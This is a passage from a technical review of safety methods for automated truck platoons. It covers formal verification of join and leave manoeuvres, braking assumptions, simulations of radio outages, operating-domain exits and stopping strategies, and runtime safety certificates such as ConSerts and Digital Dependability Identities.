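The method guarantees that a truck will not cause a collision, but other road users still could. When a car cuts in, the method gives the truck 4 s to restore a safe distance and assumes that the car will not brake harder than 1 m/s² during that time. If the car does brake harder, the computer corrects the assumption, but by then even full braking may be too late to avoid a collision.

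A truck that hits an obstacle stops sooner than it could by braking alone. In Mair and Althoff's design, a truck that expects a collision therefore warns the trucks behind it, so that they can try to stop before the point of impact. If the warning does not arrive, the next truck's computer continues as if no collision were expected. Protection against pile-ups therefore depends on the radio, unlike the procedure for changing braking limits.

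The most important assumption for platoons on ordinary roads is that each truck can accurately predict how hard it can brake. The intervals cover errors in position, speed, gradient, air density and wind, and allow 0.1 m/s² for other errors in predicting acceleration. If a wet patch reduces a follower's braking by 1 m/s², the error is ten times that allowance.

### Proving what the software will decide

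Besides keeping a safe distance, platooning software has to decide when a vehicle may join or leave, and a mistake could send a truck into a gap that has not opened yet. *Formal verification of autonomous vehicle platooning* (Kamali, Dennis and colleagues, 2017) examines these decisions for a platoon in which automated vehicles follow a lead vehicle with a professional driver.

They used model checking, in which a computer works through every state that a program or model can reach and looks for one that breaks a stated rule. A vehicle joining in the middle of the platoon first asks the leader for permission, and the leader tells the vehicle behind the chosen place to drop back. When the gap is large enough, the leader agrees and a driver steers the joining vehicle into the lane. The automation then takes over the speed, and it takes over the steering once the vehicle is close enough to the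 one ahead. In an earlier version of the work, *Formal Verification of Autonomous Vehicle Platooning* (Kamali, Dennis and colleagues, 2016), the leader waits for a gap of about 17 m, automatic steering starts below 20 m and the normal gap is about 5 m.

#### Why they split the system

Kamali and colleagues wanted to check the decision-making code that runs in the vehicle, which they considered important for certification. The code stores information from sensors and messages as "beliefs" and uses them to select its next action from a list of plans. Only one model checker, AJPF, could analyse such programs, and it could not handle time limits. It was also far too slow for a whole platoon, since checking some properties of a single vehicle's program took up to 12 hours.

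The verification was therefore split between two tools. AJPF checked the code of one vehicle, with simple models in place of the vehicle's controls and the rest of the platoon. Uppaal checked the timing of a leader and three followers in less than 3 s, using a simplified model of each decision program.

To check the code, Kamali and colleagues removed all time limits from the models of its surroundings. The untimed models allow more sequences of events than the timed ones, so a rule that holds in all of these sequences also holds when the time limits are restored. The two sets of results together therefore count as a proof about one system, because none of the rules mixes beliefs with time limits.

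#### What they proved

Verification with AJPF confirmed that a joining vehicle's program never starts a lane change without the leader's agreement. The program also never switches on automatic speed control before registering the lane change, or automatic steering before registering that the vehicle is close enough. When a vehicle leaves, the program does not switch off automatic speed control until the leader has agreed, which happens only after the gap has widened.

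A program that never did anything would satisfy rules of this kind, so Kamali and colleagues also proved that certain actions eventually happen. For example, a vehicle that asks to join and receives an agreement eventually starts to change lane.

The researchers used Uppaal to confirm that whenever a vehicle has permission to enter the platoon, the vehicle behind the chosen place has already dropped back. They also found that joining takes 50 to 90 s and leaving takes 30 to 50 s. These figures depend on times they supplied, such as 15 to 25 s for a lane change.

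#### What they left out

The proofs cover the program's decisions and leave the brakes, engine and steering to other methods. They assume, for example, that a vehicle told to open a gap always does so within 15 s. The rules are also stated in terms of the program's beliefs, so if a faulty sensor reports that the vehicle is close enough, the program may switch on automatic steering at the wrong distance without breaking any rule.

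The leader handles only one request at a time. This prevents a dangerous combination in which one vehicle leaves while another joins just behind it, and the platoon then closes the gap on the newcomer. Because the proof relies on this restriction, it does not cover designs in which manoeuvres overlap.

Kamali and colleagues' verification does not cover radio failures. They reason that a platoon with unreliable communication would dissolve, but the code they verified contained no procedure for dissolving it. When they considered adding one, together with a procedure for recoverable delays, the number of possible states grew so large that AJPF could not verify any property.

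A driver carries out every lane change in this system. The model allows for failed lane changes, but a platoon with driverless followers would need automated lane changes and a new proof that covers them.

### Evidence for the assumptions

A false assumption hid an error in Kamali and colleagues' first attempt. Their initial model of the surroundings assumed that every command to change lane succeeded. The decision program had no plans for a failed lane change, and the model checker could not detect the omission because no lane change ever failed in the model. A driving simulation exposed the problem, and they corrected both the model and the program. They conclude that formal verification cannot establish whether a model of the surroundings is realistic, and rely on simulation and tests with physical vehicles for that.

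In their simulations, Mair and Althoff drew sensor measurement errors from a bell-shaped distribution, set the sensor intervals to contain 99 per cent of the values and cut off the rest, so no simulated measurement could fall outside its interval. If a real sensor had the same distribution without the cut-off, about one reading in a hundred would fall outside, or one every 10 s on average at ten readings a second. Most of these readings would do no harm, because a collision would also require hard braking and a very small margin at that moment. Still, a developer would need data from real sensors in rain, spray and darkness to know how often readings fall outside the interval and how large the errors are.

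Braking ability is harder to measure than distance. Lygeros and Lynch considered letting each vehicle estimate its own braking ability, so that a platoon could admit only suitable vehicles or put those with the weakest brakes in front. They expected the estimate to come from the anti-lock braking system and to remain inaccurate until the vehicle had braked as hard as it could. Trucks rarely brake that hard in normal traffic, and doing so just to take a measurement would endanger the vehicles behind.

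A developer can avoid the measurement by assuming the worst case, but the vehicles must then drive farther apart. Lygeros and Lynch treated braking rates from 4.41 to 9.32 m/s² as realistic. If the follower brakes at the lowest rate and the vehicle ahead at the highest, the safe distance at 25 m/s with a delay of 0.2 s is 42 m. This is a time gap of 1.7 s, longer than the 1.5 s that ENSEMBLE chose for trucks with a driver in every cab.

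A platoon that drives closer needs evidence that its trucks differ less than this. An operator can weigh each truck and test its brakes before departure, which covers the load and most of the wear. But the road's grip can change within a few metres, and Lygeros and Lynch thought the situation looked hopeless on roads with patches of ice. An operator can't tell from a brake test at the depot how much distance a follower on ice needs when the truck ahead brakes on dry asphalt.

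## Simulations of lost communication and departure from the operating domain

Whether a following truck can stop in time depends on the road, the weather, the brakes and the radio, all of which can change during a journey. An operational design domain (ODD) sets limits on these conditions. When a platoon crosses one of these limits, the evidence gathered for driving inside the ODD no longer applies, although the trucks may drive on for some time without any visible problem.

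### Ways out of the domain

Events outside the trucks can take a platoon out of its operating domain (ODD), for example when rain starts, road works replace the lane markings or a car cuts in. ENSEMBLE's proposed ODD for driverless following trucks already includes many such events. A platoon of up to three trucks must cope with road works, accidents, pedestrians near the freight hubs and deer on the road, by day and by night. It must also handle bad weather, because dry conditions can't be guaranteed on routes of up to about four hours. But Willemsen and colleagues give no limits for rain, snow or wind, so a runtime monitor would have no thresholds to compare its measurements with. They also leave the required road properties undefined until developers know what the trucks can do.

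A platoon can also leave its operating domain because of a problem in one truck, such as a fading radio signal, overheated brakes or a dirty sensor. Even a truck with no fault may brake worse than the platoon's settings assume. *Final Version Functional specification for white-label truck* (Mascalchi, Willemsen and colleagues, 2022), which sets out ENSEMBLE's technical requirements, cites figures from the tyre maker Goodyear for a 40-tonne truck braking from 80 km/h on a wet road. The truck needs up to 25 m more to stop on new tyres of the worst wet-grip class in use than on tyres of the best class. At 80 km/h, 25 m is a time gap of more than 1.1 s.

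A single truck can also leave the domain while the others stay inside it. Mascalchi and colleagues compare one of ENSEMBLE's driverless followers, which depend on a leader, with an automated truck that drives alone. Both detect lanes, other vehicles and free space, and plan their own path over the next few seconds. The follower does not need software to recognise traffic lights or plan a route, because the lead driver does both. If it loses its leader, it can still avoid the car in front, but it cannot determine which exit to take or detect a red light unless the light transmits its state by radio.

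### Sorting radio outages into states

Radio loss is easier to simulate than ice or worn brakes. Messages usually go missing a few at a time rather than all at once, so *Characterization of Transient Communication Outages into States to Enable Autonomous Fault Tolerance* (Hasan, Girs and Uhlemann, 2023) grades each link as good, fair or poor. Each vehicle counts how many messages in a row it has missed from the vehicle ahead and, separately, from the leader. At ten messages a second, every missing message adds 0.1 s of silence. A link is good until the count reaches a first threshold, fair from there until it reaches a second, higher threshold, and poor after that. The share of messages delivered would be a less useful measure because an average can stay high during a short outage.

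The vehicle uses one of three controllers, depending on the state of the two links. The first keeps a fixed distance of 5 m and needs current data from both the leader and the vehicle ahead. CACC, as used here, needs radio data only from the vehicle ahead, and ACC needs none.

| Link to the vehicle ahead | Link to the leader | Response | Gap at 100 km/h |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | Good | Fixed-distance controller | 5 m |
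| Good | Fair | Same controller, gap widened by a quarter | 6.3 m |
| Good | Poor | CACC | 15.9 m |
| Fair | Any | CACC, gap widened by a quarter | 19.9 m |
| Poor | Any | ACC | 35.4 m |

Each vehicle makes this choice for itself. The last vehicle, which is furthest from the leader and loses the most messages, can drop back while those near the front stay close together. When messages arrive again, the vehicle moves back up the table and closes the gap.

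Hasan and colleagues tested the method on seven simulated vehicles at 100 km/h. To crowd the radio channel, they added 400 other vehicles, each sending 50 messages a second. The leader sped up and slowed down by 10 km/h in a five-second cycle. With only the controller that keeps a 5 m gap, the last vehicle crashed in three of five runs. The leader's data reached it with an average delay of 0.43 s, during which a vehicle at 100 km/h travels 12 m. CACC alone and ACC alone, which keep longer gaps, avoided collisions.

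With switching turned on, no vehicles collided in this scenario at any of the 13 pairs of thresholds tested. The thresholds ranged from one to four lost messages for a fair link and from three to six for a poor one. With low thresholds, the rear vehicles changed state so often that their gaps swung between about 10 and 15 m. At most of the higher thresholds, the ride was smoother and all but the last two vehicles kept gaps of 5 to 10 m. In lighter traffic with a less crowded channel, the higher thresholds let the whole platoon hold steady gaps of around 5 m.

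The efficiency results are weaker than the collision results because the simulations did not calculate fuel consumption. Hasan and colleagues assumed that a shorter gap saves more fuel, though they acknowledge that frequent speed changes waste some of it.

The method grew out of a simpler one that Hasan, Al Ahad and colleagues tested in *A Fault-Tolerant Controller Manager for Platooning Simulation* (2019) on eight vehicles surrounded by 50 others. Without the controller manager, at a gap of 5 m, the sixth vehicle ran into the fifth after 58 s and the two behind crashed as well. At 10 m, the last vehicle still hit the one ahead after about 95 s. The manager prevented the crashes at both gaps. In one run, the sixth vehicle widened its gap after two lost messages and, after a third, switched to a controller that needed no data from the leader. In another run with a higher threshold, after three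 losses it only widened its gap, which was also enough to prevent a crash.

The 2019 simulations also show why a vehicle may switch back and forth between controllers. In the runs that started with a 10 m gap, the last vehicle returned to the closer controller whenever its link to the leader recovered. The leader was still far away, so the link usually failed again by the next check 0.1 s later. The vehicle therefore spent most of its time using the controller that did not need this link.

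### Emergency braking during an outage

In a harder test than steady driving, the 2023 study by Hasan and colleagues had the leader meet an imaginary obstacle and the platoon brake at 8 m/s². In the simplest version, every vehicle braked fully as soon as it received the warning. Even with switching turned on, collisions occurred at 7 of the 13 threshold settings. None occurred at the four settings that widened the gap after a single lost message, but they were among those that made the ride less smooth and probably wasted fuel.

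When the vehicles started from longer gaps, 10 m for the closest controller and 1 s for CACC, they again collided at 7 settings, this time including all four in which a vehicle reacted to a single lost message. Hasan and colleagues explain that a vehicle that starts 10 m back and then drops back further receives a weaker signal, loses more messages and ends up using ACC, which handles sudden full braking poorly. Each of these two tests gave only one yes-or-no result per setting, so part of the pattern may be chance. Still, a developer can't assume that a longer gap is always safer if it also weakens the radio link.

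Coordinated braking led to far fewer collisions. The leader brakes gently at once and broadcasts a time at which every vehicle will brake fully. The vehicles behind it also brake gently when they receive the message, except the last one, which immediately brakes fully because no platoon vehicle is behind it. A vehicle that misses the message has time to detect the gentle braking with its radar. Hasan and colleagues ran this method 65 times with deliberately short gaps and recorded one collision, compared with 44 when every vehicle braked fully on receiving the warning. In that collision, the warning reached the last vehicle 1.6 s late, and a link counted as poor only after six lost messages, so the vehicle had not dropped back far enough.

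Delaying full braking increases the leader's stopping distance. The leader needs 61 m to stop if it brakes fully at once, but 79 m if it first brakes at 3 m/s² for the 1.12 s that the method allows under CACC or ACC in heavy radio traffic. With an obstacle 70 m away, the method would protect the platoon's vehicles from one another, but the leader would hit the obstacle.

These simulations leave out much of what makes braking dangerous for trucks. All the vehicles brake equally well, at 8 m/s², which is harder than the trucks brake in the earlier examples, and slopes, wind and differences in load do not affect them. At a time gap of 0.3 s, a 5 per cent difference in braking can be enough to cause a collision. Hasan and colleagues assume that all vehicles limit their braking to that of the weakest one. This requires knowing how well each vehicle can brake, but Mascalchi and colleagues report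 that no sensor or algorithm could estimate this reliably.

The radio model also assumes a clear line of sight, which trailers, bends and hills can block. The most important limitation is that only the radio fails in the simulations. Heavy rain could make the road slippery and impair the radar at the same time, and simulating one failure at a time provides little evidence about how a platoon would behave in those conditions.

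### From CACC to ACC to a stop

Suppose two trucks with equal brakes drive at 90 km/h (25 m/s) with a CACC time gap of 0.5 s, or 12.5 m. If the follower starts to brake 0.2 s after the truck ahead when the radio works, the safe-distance formula requires a gap of 5 m. If it needs 0.8 s with radar alone, the required gap is 20 m, so losing the radio makes the 12.5 m gap too short.

When the radio fails, the follower needs a longer gap and is immediately 7.5 m too close. If the truck ahead then brakes at 6 m/s², the follower hits it 3 s later at a closing speed of 17 km/h. Switching the software from CACC to ACC does not prevent the collision, because the switch takes a fraction of a second but widening the gap takes much longer.

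The follower can protect itself sooner by slowing down. If it brakes gently at 1 m/s², its lower speed and the growing gap make it safe after about 1.4 s. It is still less than 14 m behind at that point and must keep driving more slowly than the truck ahead. It can match that truck's speed again only when the gap has reached 20 m. If it drives 2 m/s slower, reaching 20 m takes almost 5 s from the start of braking, and reaching a normal ACC gap of 1.2 s, or 30 m, takes about 10 s. In a platoon of three, if both followers lose radio contact, the last truck has to drop back twice as far.

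Detecting the outage takes additional time. At ten messages a second, six missing messages mean another 0.6 s of driving with too small a gap. This is why the vehicle widens the gap while the link is still fair. In the example, widening it by a quarter, to 15.6 m, cuts the shortfall from 7.5 to 4.4 m before the radio fails completely. The remaining 4.4 m must open after the switch to ACC, because in Hasan and colleagues' design the vehicle must order that switch within 10 ms of the link becoming poor.

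Suppose that spray then blinds the follower's radar. ACC can no longer measure the distance, so a driver would have to take over, and a truck without a driver has to stop. To stop in a parking area or on the shoulder, the truck needs working sensors, and to change lanes to get there, it needs the leader's cooperation by radio. The radar and radio have both failed, so the truck has to stop in its lane. To avoid this, it would have to treat a long radio outage as a reason to end the journey, even though ACC was working well, and start looking for a place to stop while it still had its radar.

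### Where driverless trucks can stop

In ENSEMBLE's design, a driverless follower could stop in a parking area, on the hard shoulder or in its lane. Willemsen and colleagues say the choice would probably depend on whether the truck can still control its speed and steering, whether it can reach the other trucks and the roadside by radio, whether it has a connection to its control centre, and how well it perceives its surroundings. They leave the exact triggers to a separate safety analysis. ENSEMBLE never built this version, so there are no test results on how often a truck would reach the shoulder rather than stop in its lane.

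Ordinary traffic could cut a follower off from its leader without any fault in the trucks, and the follower may then have to stop in a minimal risk manoeuvre. Willemsen and colleagues list many places where a platoon may split. The leader can pass a green light that turns red before the last truck arrives, or cars from a slip road can merge between the trucks at several points at once. At a crowded exit, part of the platoon may be left standing on the motorway.

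Some of the remedies that Willemsen and colleagues propose would change the law or the road. A platoon could count legally as one vehicle, so that the last truck may follow the first through a red light, or road authorities could build waiting areas beyond traffic lights where the trucks regroup. Other remedies involve only the trucks. A platoon split at a roundabout could circle until its trucks regroup, and illuminated signs on the trucks could warn intruding drivers. Willemsen and colleagues conclude that driverless followers require changes to infrastructure and traffic rules, which need the agreement of lawmakers and the public. An operator whose platoon depends on these changes can't make it safe on an existing route by improving the trucks alone.

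They also suggest driving close enough together to discourage cars from cutting in. This conflicts with the response to a failing radio, in which a follower changes to ACC and opens a gap of 30 m or more. The car in the PATH trial in Virginia cut into a gap of about 35 m. Widening the gap therefore protects a follower from a rear-end collision but makes it more likely that a car will cut in between it and its leader. The simulations of radio outages included no cars cutting in.

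A stationary truck is also a danger to other road users. Suppose a truck stops in its lane in fog, and the driver of a car travelling at 100 km/h sees it from 100 m away. If the driver reacts after one second and brakes at 4 m/s² on the wet road, the car hits the truck at about 50 km/h. Fog and snow are among the most likely reasons for an automated truck to stop, and they also make it harder for other drivers to see the truck in time.

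ENSEMBLE describes each of the three stops for a single faulty truck that the others leave behind. Bad weather affects every truck in the platoon. If both followers reach their limits within seconds of each other, they may try to stop on the same stretch of shoulder, or one may stop in the lane while the other is still trying to pass it. Several platoons with the same software could stop along the same few kilometres, so that drivers who avoid one obstacle soon meet another. It would be safer for the lead driver to take the whole platoon to a parking area before the followers reach their limits. That requires a warning some minutes in advance, and in a platoon without any driver, the lead truck's automation would have to determine when to do this.

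This also affects how readily a runtime monitor should stop the truck. Stopping at the slightest sign that the truck may be outside the ODD reduces the risk of driving outside it but causes more stops on the motorway. To justify the monitor's settings, a developer needs estimates of the risks of both driving outside the ODD and stopping on the motorway, including the risks to people outside the platoon.

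### Recognising the exit

Every response described so far depends on the truck detecting that something has changed. A lost radio link is comparatively easy to detect because messages normally arrive at a known rate. But rules that prevent congestion on the radio channel can make vehicles send less often, which a receiver could mistake for an outage. Hasan and colleagues propose including the sender's current message rate in each message.

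ENSEMBLE's test with trucks from seven brands revealed another weakness. The trucks sent control messages every 0.05 s and reported a timeout after 0.15 s. Mascalchi and colleagues point out that two messages can therefore go missing without triggering a timeout. If one of them contained the only copy of a request to split the platoon, the request would be lost without warning. They suggest repeating such information in several messages.

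A loss of grip gives no comparable signal, because it may not affect a truck's motion until the truck brakes. ENSEMBLE requires each driverless truck to estimate its braking ability from its own condition and a prediction of the road ahead. Mascalchi and colleagues say nobody could yet make this estimate reliably.

A departure from the operating domain is hardest to handle when it impairs the sensor needed to detect it. Snow on a camera lens, for example, hides the road, including any snow on it. A radar that receives no echo may be facing an empty lane or may be blocked by slush. A truck can compare sources that fail in different ways, such as its radar distance and the position that the truck ahead sends by radio. If the two disagree, at least one is wrong, but the comparison doesn't show which. The comparison stops working if the radio also fails, and it may miss an error that both sources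 share. Developers can also test statistically whether camera images resemble the training data, but this test still relies on the camera.

A safer rule is to treat the truck as outside its ODD unless there is positive evidence that it is inside. The truck would then widen its gap whenever it could not confirm the road's grip, even without proof of ice. On a wet motorway it might do so most of the time, and the operator would lose much of the benefit of driving close together.

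The guidance by Hawkins and colleagues makes operation outside the intended context a separate part of the safety argument, so a developer cannot just assume that the system will stay within that context. For a driverless following truck, the developer would have to show that the truck detects each plausible exit early enough and can still carry out a manoeuvre with the equipment that remains. The truck in the example, with its radio lost and its radar blinded, would fail this test if its only planned stop relied on both.

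Detecting an exit also requires a boundary precise enough to check, such as a limit on rainfall, road grip or lost messages rather than "adverse weather". Developers can derive such limits from data by recording the conditions in which the system performed well and treating the rest as outside the domain. Hasan and colleagues did this on a small scale by turning their simulation results into "safety contracts", each of which states what a controller guarantees while certain conditions hold. One allows ACC at a time gap of 0.4 s or more at 100 km/h, provided the on-board sensors work.

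The simulation results cast doubt on that limit. In tests of coordinated braking without the switching method, none of the five runs under ACC at 0.4 s ended in a collision, but one of the five at 0.5 s did, although the contract also allows that gap. Five runs can easily miss a danger. If one emergency stop in five caused a collision, a set of five runs would still have no collisions about a third of the time.

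More data would make each limit more certain, but the conditions also interact. A gap that is safe in rain with a good radio link may be unsafe in the same rain with a poor one. Dividing five conditions, such as rain, grip, load, speed and message loss, into ten ranges each gives 100,000 combinations. Many of the dangerous ones are rare on the road, so a record of ordinary journeys will contain few or no examples of them.

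## Safety certificates evaluated while driving

Conditions such as rain, grip and message loss already give 100,000 combinations for a single platoon, and the choice of trucks multiplies that number. If seven manufacturers each have ten combinations of truck model and software version on the road, there are 70 kinds of truck. Because their order matters, they can form 4,900 different platoons of two and 343,000 of three. No manufacturer could test all of these before release, and every software update would add more.

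*Dynamic Safety Certification for Collaborative Embedded Systems at Runtime* (Velasco Moncada, Schneider and colleagues, 2021) points out that conventional certification usually needs a complete description of the system and its surroundings in advance. Nobody can supply one for a platoon that forms on the road. A developer can assume the worst about every possible partner, but with realistic variation in braking performance, this leads to time gaps of about 1.7 s between vehicles.

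An alternative is runtime certification, in which engineers prepare the safety argument before release but leave some of its conditions open, and the trucks check those conditions when they meet and while they drive. A truck then has to allow only for the worst case in its present situation, not the worst case in every situation it might meet (Reich, Schneider and colleagues, 2020, *Engineering of Runtime Safety Monitors for Cyber-Physical Systems with Digital Dependability Identities*).

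### Monitoring the assumptions of a safety case

Rushby (2008), in *Runtime Certification*, proposed using the safety case as the source of what to monitor. He writes the argument as a logical statement:

*A*₁, …, *A*ₙ, *S* ⊢ *R*.

This means that if the assumptions *A*₁ to *A*ₙ hold, one can prove that the system *S* meets the requirement *R*. For a platoon, *R* could be that the follower never touches the truck ahead, and *S* could be the follower's controller. One assumption might be that messages arrive within 0.2 s, and another that the follower can brake at 5.73 m/s² or more. Once engineers have stated the assumptions this way, they can build monitors for those that a vehicle can check. Rushby wanted such monitoring to add to analysis and testing before release, not to replace them, and someone still has to prove that the assumptions are sufficient.

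Rushby's examples come from aviation, where certified software rarely fails in the conditions its designers anticipated. He expects most failures to come from violated assumptions. In August 2005, a Boeing 777 near Perth moved wildly after the unit that measures its motion restarted with two faulty accelerometers. The restart procedure assumed that at most one could be faulty. Rushby adds that a monitor could not feasibly have checked this assumption, because a computer can't always tell that a component has failed. For such cases he suggests recording how the software behaves during testing and raising an alarm when it behaves differently in service. The alarm may indicate a fault or just an untested situation, so sometimes the right response is only to log it.

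A second incident shows why the choice of monitored property matters. In February 2005, two engines of an Airbus A340 stopped for lack of fuel while other tanks still held plenty. The computer in charge calculated the right pump commands but could not transmit them. The computers' requirements were faulty, so a monitor that checked the computers against each requirement would have found nothing wrong. Checking that the pumps ran at least once an hour relates more directly to the danger of engines running out of fuel. The equivalent in a platoon is to monitor the gap between vehicles and their closing speed, as well as whether the radio unit is working.

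### How a conditional certificate works

Rushby's examples mostly concern a single aircraft. *Conditional Safety Certification of Open Adaptive Systems* (Schneider and Trapp, 2013) extended the idea to systems that meet in operation. Unlike an ordinary certificate, a Conditional Safety Certificate, or ConSert, sets out several levels of safety and the conditions under which each applies.

Each level is a guarantee, such as keeping a safe distance at a short gap. The engineers rank the guarantees from best to worst, and the last one is usually very weak and has no conditions. A guarantee can depend on demands, which are safety properties a partner must provide, for example that the truck ahead sends a sufficiently accurate speed. It can also depend on runtime evidence, which is the yes-or-no result of a check made during operation, such as whether the radio delay is below a limit. The engineers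 combine demands and evidence with Boolean AND and OR.

Most of the work takes place before release. Engineers analyse the hazards of the whole cooperation and trace each one to its causes. They handle causes inside their own vehicle with conventional methods and address causes outside it through demands or runtime evidence. Safety experts, an independent organisation or an authority then check the argument by hand, including what follows from each set of conditions.

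The evaluation starts with the vehicle that needs no guarantees from the others. It checks its evidence, determines the best guarantee it can give and sends this to its partner. The partner compares the guarantee with its demands, adds its own evidence and determines the best guarantee it can give in turn. The result can set the permitted gap or speed. The vehicles repeat the evaluation as conditions change. This takes little computing power because developers can convert the logic into a compact chart of yes-or-no questions.

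A group of safe vehicles is not automatically safe, so Schneider, Reich and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamic Risk Management in Cyber Physical Systems*, make one system responsible for the whole cooperation while it lasts. Their example is a round baler, a farm machine that controls the speed and steering of the tractor pulling it. The baler's manufacturer has to analyse what could go wrong with the pair, such as unwanted acceleration, but it only needs to know which guarantees the tractor offers, not how the tractor works internally.

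### Losing one piece of evidence

Reich and colleagues developed ConSerts for a platoon of two trucks in which a person drives the lead truck and the automation controls the follower's speed. They rate following closer than the safe distance as an ASIL D hazard. They make the follower responsible for the platoon's safety because only the follower can bring the platoon to a safe state when the radio fails.

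The follower needs to know how fast the lead truck is going, and the lead truck can measure this better than the follower can from behind. The lead truck determines its speed from its wheel sensors and, separately, from its engine speed. With both methods working, it guarantees that the speed it sends is too high by no more than 2 km/h. With only the engine-based method, it guarantees 4 km/h. The follower's two useful guarantees are then:

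- short gap = radio delay below 300 ms AND own speed reliable AND leader's speed error at most 2 km/h
- medium gap = radio delay below 300 ms AND own speed reliable AND leader's speed error at most 4 km/h

If neither condition holds, the follower offers no guarantee for platooning.

| What has failed | Lead truck's guarantee | Follower's guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Error at most 2 km/h | Short gap |
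| Wheel-speed measurement | Error at most 4 km/h | Medium gap |
| Both speed measurements | None | No platooning |
| Radio delay limit | Error at most 2 km/h, but the data arrive too late | No platooning |

In the second row, a fault in the lead truck causes a follower with no fault of its own to lose its short-gap guarantee. The platoon can continue at a longer gap instead of breaking up.

Reich and colleagues do not translate the guarantees into metres, but the safe-distance formula gives an idea of how they affect the gap. If the lead truck's reported speed is too high, the follower's estimate of its stopping distance is too long. When both trucks appear to be travelling at 25 m/s and can brake at 6 m/s², with a delay of 0.3 s, the required gap is 9.8 m for a speed error of up to 2 km/h and 12.0 m for an error of up to 4 km/h.

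A follower driving 9.8 m behind the lead truck when the wheel sensors fail is suddenly 2.2 m too close. If the lead truck really is travelling at 25 m/s and holds that speed, the follower can make up the shortfall by braking at 1 m/s² for about half a second. Neither guarantee covers the follower during that time, so the shorter gap needs some margin for the change from one guarantee to the other.

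The brakes matter much more than the speed error. In this example, the trucks monitor their speeds but rely on worst-case assumptions for braking. Reich and colleagues mention one possible assumption, that the lead truck brakes no harder than 9.81 m/s². If the follower can brake at only 5 m/s², the short gap becomes 39.5 m and the medium gap 40.9 m. Both are time gaps of about 1.6 s, so the extra evidence about speed barely shortens the gap. The lead truck could commit to a braking limit, as in Mair and Althoff's protocol, but the follower would still need a reliable estimate of its own braking, which Mascalchi and colleagues found missing.

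### Changing the gap gradually

A ConSert guarantee either holds or fails, so a small change in one measurement can move a truck to a different level. If the truck then responds abruptly, for example by braking unexpectedly hard in front of another truck, it can create a new hazard. *Contract-Based Safety Certification for the Dynamic Adaptation Behavior of Networked Embedded Systems* (Müller, 2019) develops dynamic safety contracts that can also pass on quantities such as speed and distance, so a follower can adjust its gap in small steps.

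Müller separates the agreement to cooperate from the checks during cooperation. Before forming a platoon, the vehicles compare their capabilities and choose a suitable mode, which can take some time. Once they are driving together, each vehicle evaluates its contracts almost in real time. It uses data from the others but never controls them, because shared control would complicate safety analysis and liability. Each vehicle also signals whether it will continue to take part, so that if one is going to leave, the others can end the cooperation smoothly instead of treating the missing data as an emergency.

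Östberg and Bengtsson used the same term earlier, in *Run time safety analysis for automotive systems* (2013). They proposed adding a safety manager to AUTOSAR, a widely used software architecture for vehicles, to enforce the rules in such contracts when data from other vehicles are uncertain.

### Carrying certificates between manufacturers

A follower can use another manufacturer's guarantee only if both companies mean the same thing by, say, a speed error of 2 km/h. *WAP* (Schneider, Trapp and colleagues, 2021; first published in 2015) proposes Digital Dependability Identities (DDIs) for this purpose. A DDI is a machine-readable safety case for a component or a whole vehicle. It links each claim to the argument and evidence behind it, such as a hazard analysis or a fault tree (a diagram of the failures that can combine to cause a hazard), and lists what the vehicle needs from others. The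 manufacturer issues the DDI at release and keeps it up to date while the product is in use.

Companies use different methods and software for safety analysis, and Schneider, Trapp and colleagues consider it unrealistic to make them all use the same ones. They propose a common exchange format into which each company can convert its existing models, leaving out details it wants to keep secret. A central registry would let a manufacturer check a new truck against those already on the road. Each truck would also carry its own Digital Dependability Identity (DDI), so that trucks that meet unexpectedly could determine without human help whether they can cooperate safely.

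The truck does not need the whole safety case while driving, so Reich and colleagues reduce the full DDI to a runtime version containing only the guarantees, the demands, the required evidence and the logic that connects them. In their platooning example, the ConSert is the core of this version. Each manufacturer can have its truck certified with all its variants before release without seeing the other truck's design. Reich and colleagues advise keeping the number of demands small because the manufacturers have to agree on exactly what each one means.

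### Comparing the contracts with experience

Even a carefully checked contract may turn out to be wrong on the road. The runtime manager in the European research project SafeCOP therefore records every violation, as well as choosing a safe mode. Engineers can then use these records to correct the safety case, as Medawar, Scholle and Šljivo describe in *Cooperative Safety Critical CPS Platooning in SafeCOP*.

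In the platoon example, the minimum gap depends on the quality of the data. A message counts as late after 50 ms and as missing after 100 ms.

| Condition | Mode | Minimum gap |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 3 late or missing messages in a second | Cooperative | 5 m |
| 3 to 6 late or missing messages in a second | Cooperative | 10 m |
| More than 6, but the truck's own sensor data are good | ACC | 20 m |
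| ACC active, and own sensor data late or missing more than 3 times in a second | Cruise control | 30 m |

The last step is doubtful for a truck without a driver, because ordinary cruise control holds a speed and does not measure the distance ahead. Someone or something else would have to keep the 30 m distance.

If the messages arrive on time but the gap still falls below 5 m, the contract's condition was met but its guarantee failed, so the contract must be incomplete. The runtime manager logs the event and its circumstances, and the engineers can mark the corresponding claim in the safety case red for those circumstances. They can mark it green if the guarantee holds. Over many journeys, a manufacturer could learn that a contract works with most partners but fails with one type of truck or on wet roads.

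However, uneventful journeys are weak support for a contract about emergencies, since a platoon can keep a 5 m gap for months without incident if nobody brakes hard. SafeCOP's contracts, for example, require every vehicle to have a maximum braking rate between 5 and 8 m/s². If the follower can brake at 5 m/s² and the truck ahead at 8 m/s², the safe distance at 25 m/s is 23.4 m, even if the follower brakes without delay. A 5 m gap is enough only below about 42 km/h. On a motorway, every condition in the contract would be met and the runtime manager would allow the 5 m gap, so the error might not show until the first emergency stop. Medawar and colleagues acknowledge that a contract of this kind is inherently incomplete, because the safe distance also depends on the vehicles, the weather and the road.

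### Uncertain evidence

The contracts described so far treat each piece of evidence as either present or absent, but a sensor reading is often only probably right. *A Runtime Safety Analysis Concept for Open Adaptive Systems* (Kabir, Sorokos and colleagues, 2019) instead uses a Bayesian network, a model of linked variables that combines the probabilities of separate observations into a probability for each possible state of the vehicle.

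The example is a follower in a two-vehicle platoon. The network compares the gap with the safe distance and the speed with the legal limit. Both vehicles measure the gap, and their measurements may differ by at most 0.5 m. Another vehicle or a roadside unit has to confirm the speed limit, since a vehicle driving close behind another can miss a sign. The follower can be in one of six states, each with its own action.

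| State | Situation | Action |
|---|---|---|
| S0 | Gap and speed acceptable | Continue |
| S1 | Gap acceptable, speed above the limit | Slow down to the limit |
| S2 | Gap too short, speed within the limit | Slow down until the gap is long enough |
| S3 | Gap too short, speed above the limit | Slow down to correct both |
| S4 | Speed above the limit and vehicle far too close | Brake to a stop |
| S5 | Gap or speed cannot be verified | Switch to ACC |

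Kabir and colleagues first tested the network with exact values. They generated random cases and present six, each of which leads to a different state. In all six, the safe distance is 5 m, and anything below 2 m is far too close.

| Case | Gap measured by follower / leader | Speed / limit (mph) | Limit confirmed? | State |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C1 | 6.0 / 6.2 m | 48 / 50 | Yes | S0 |
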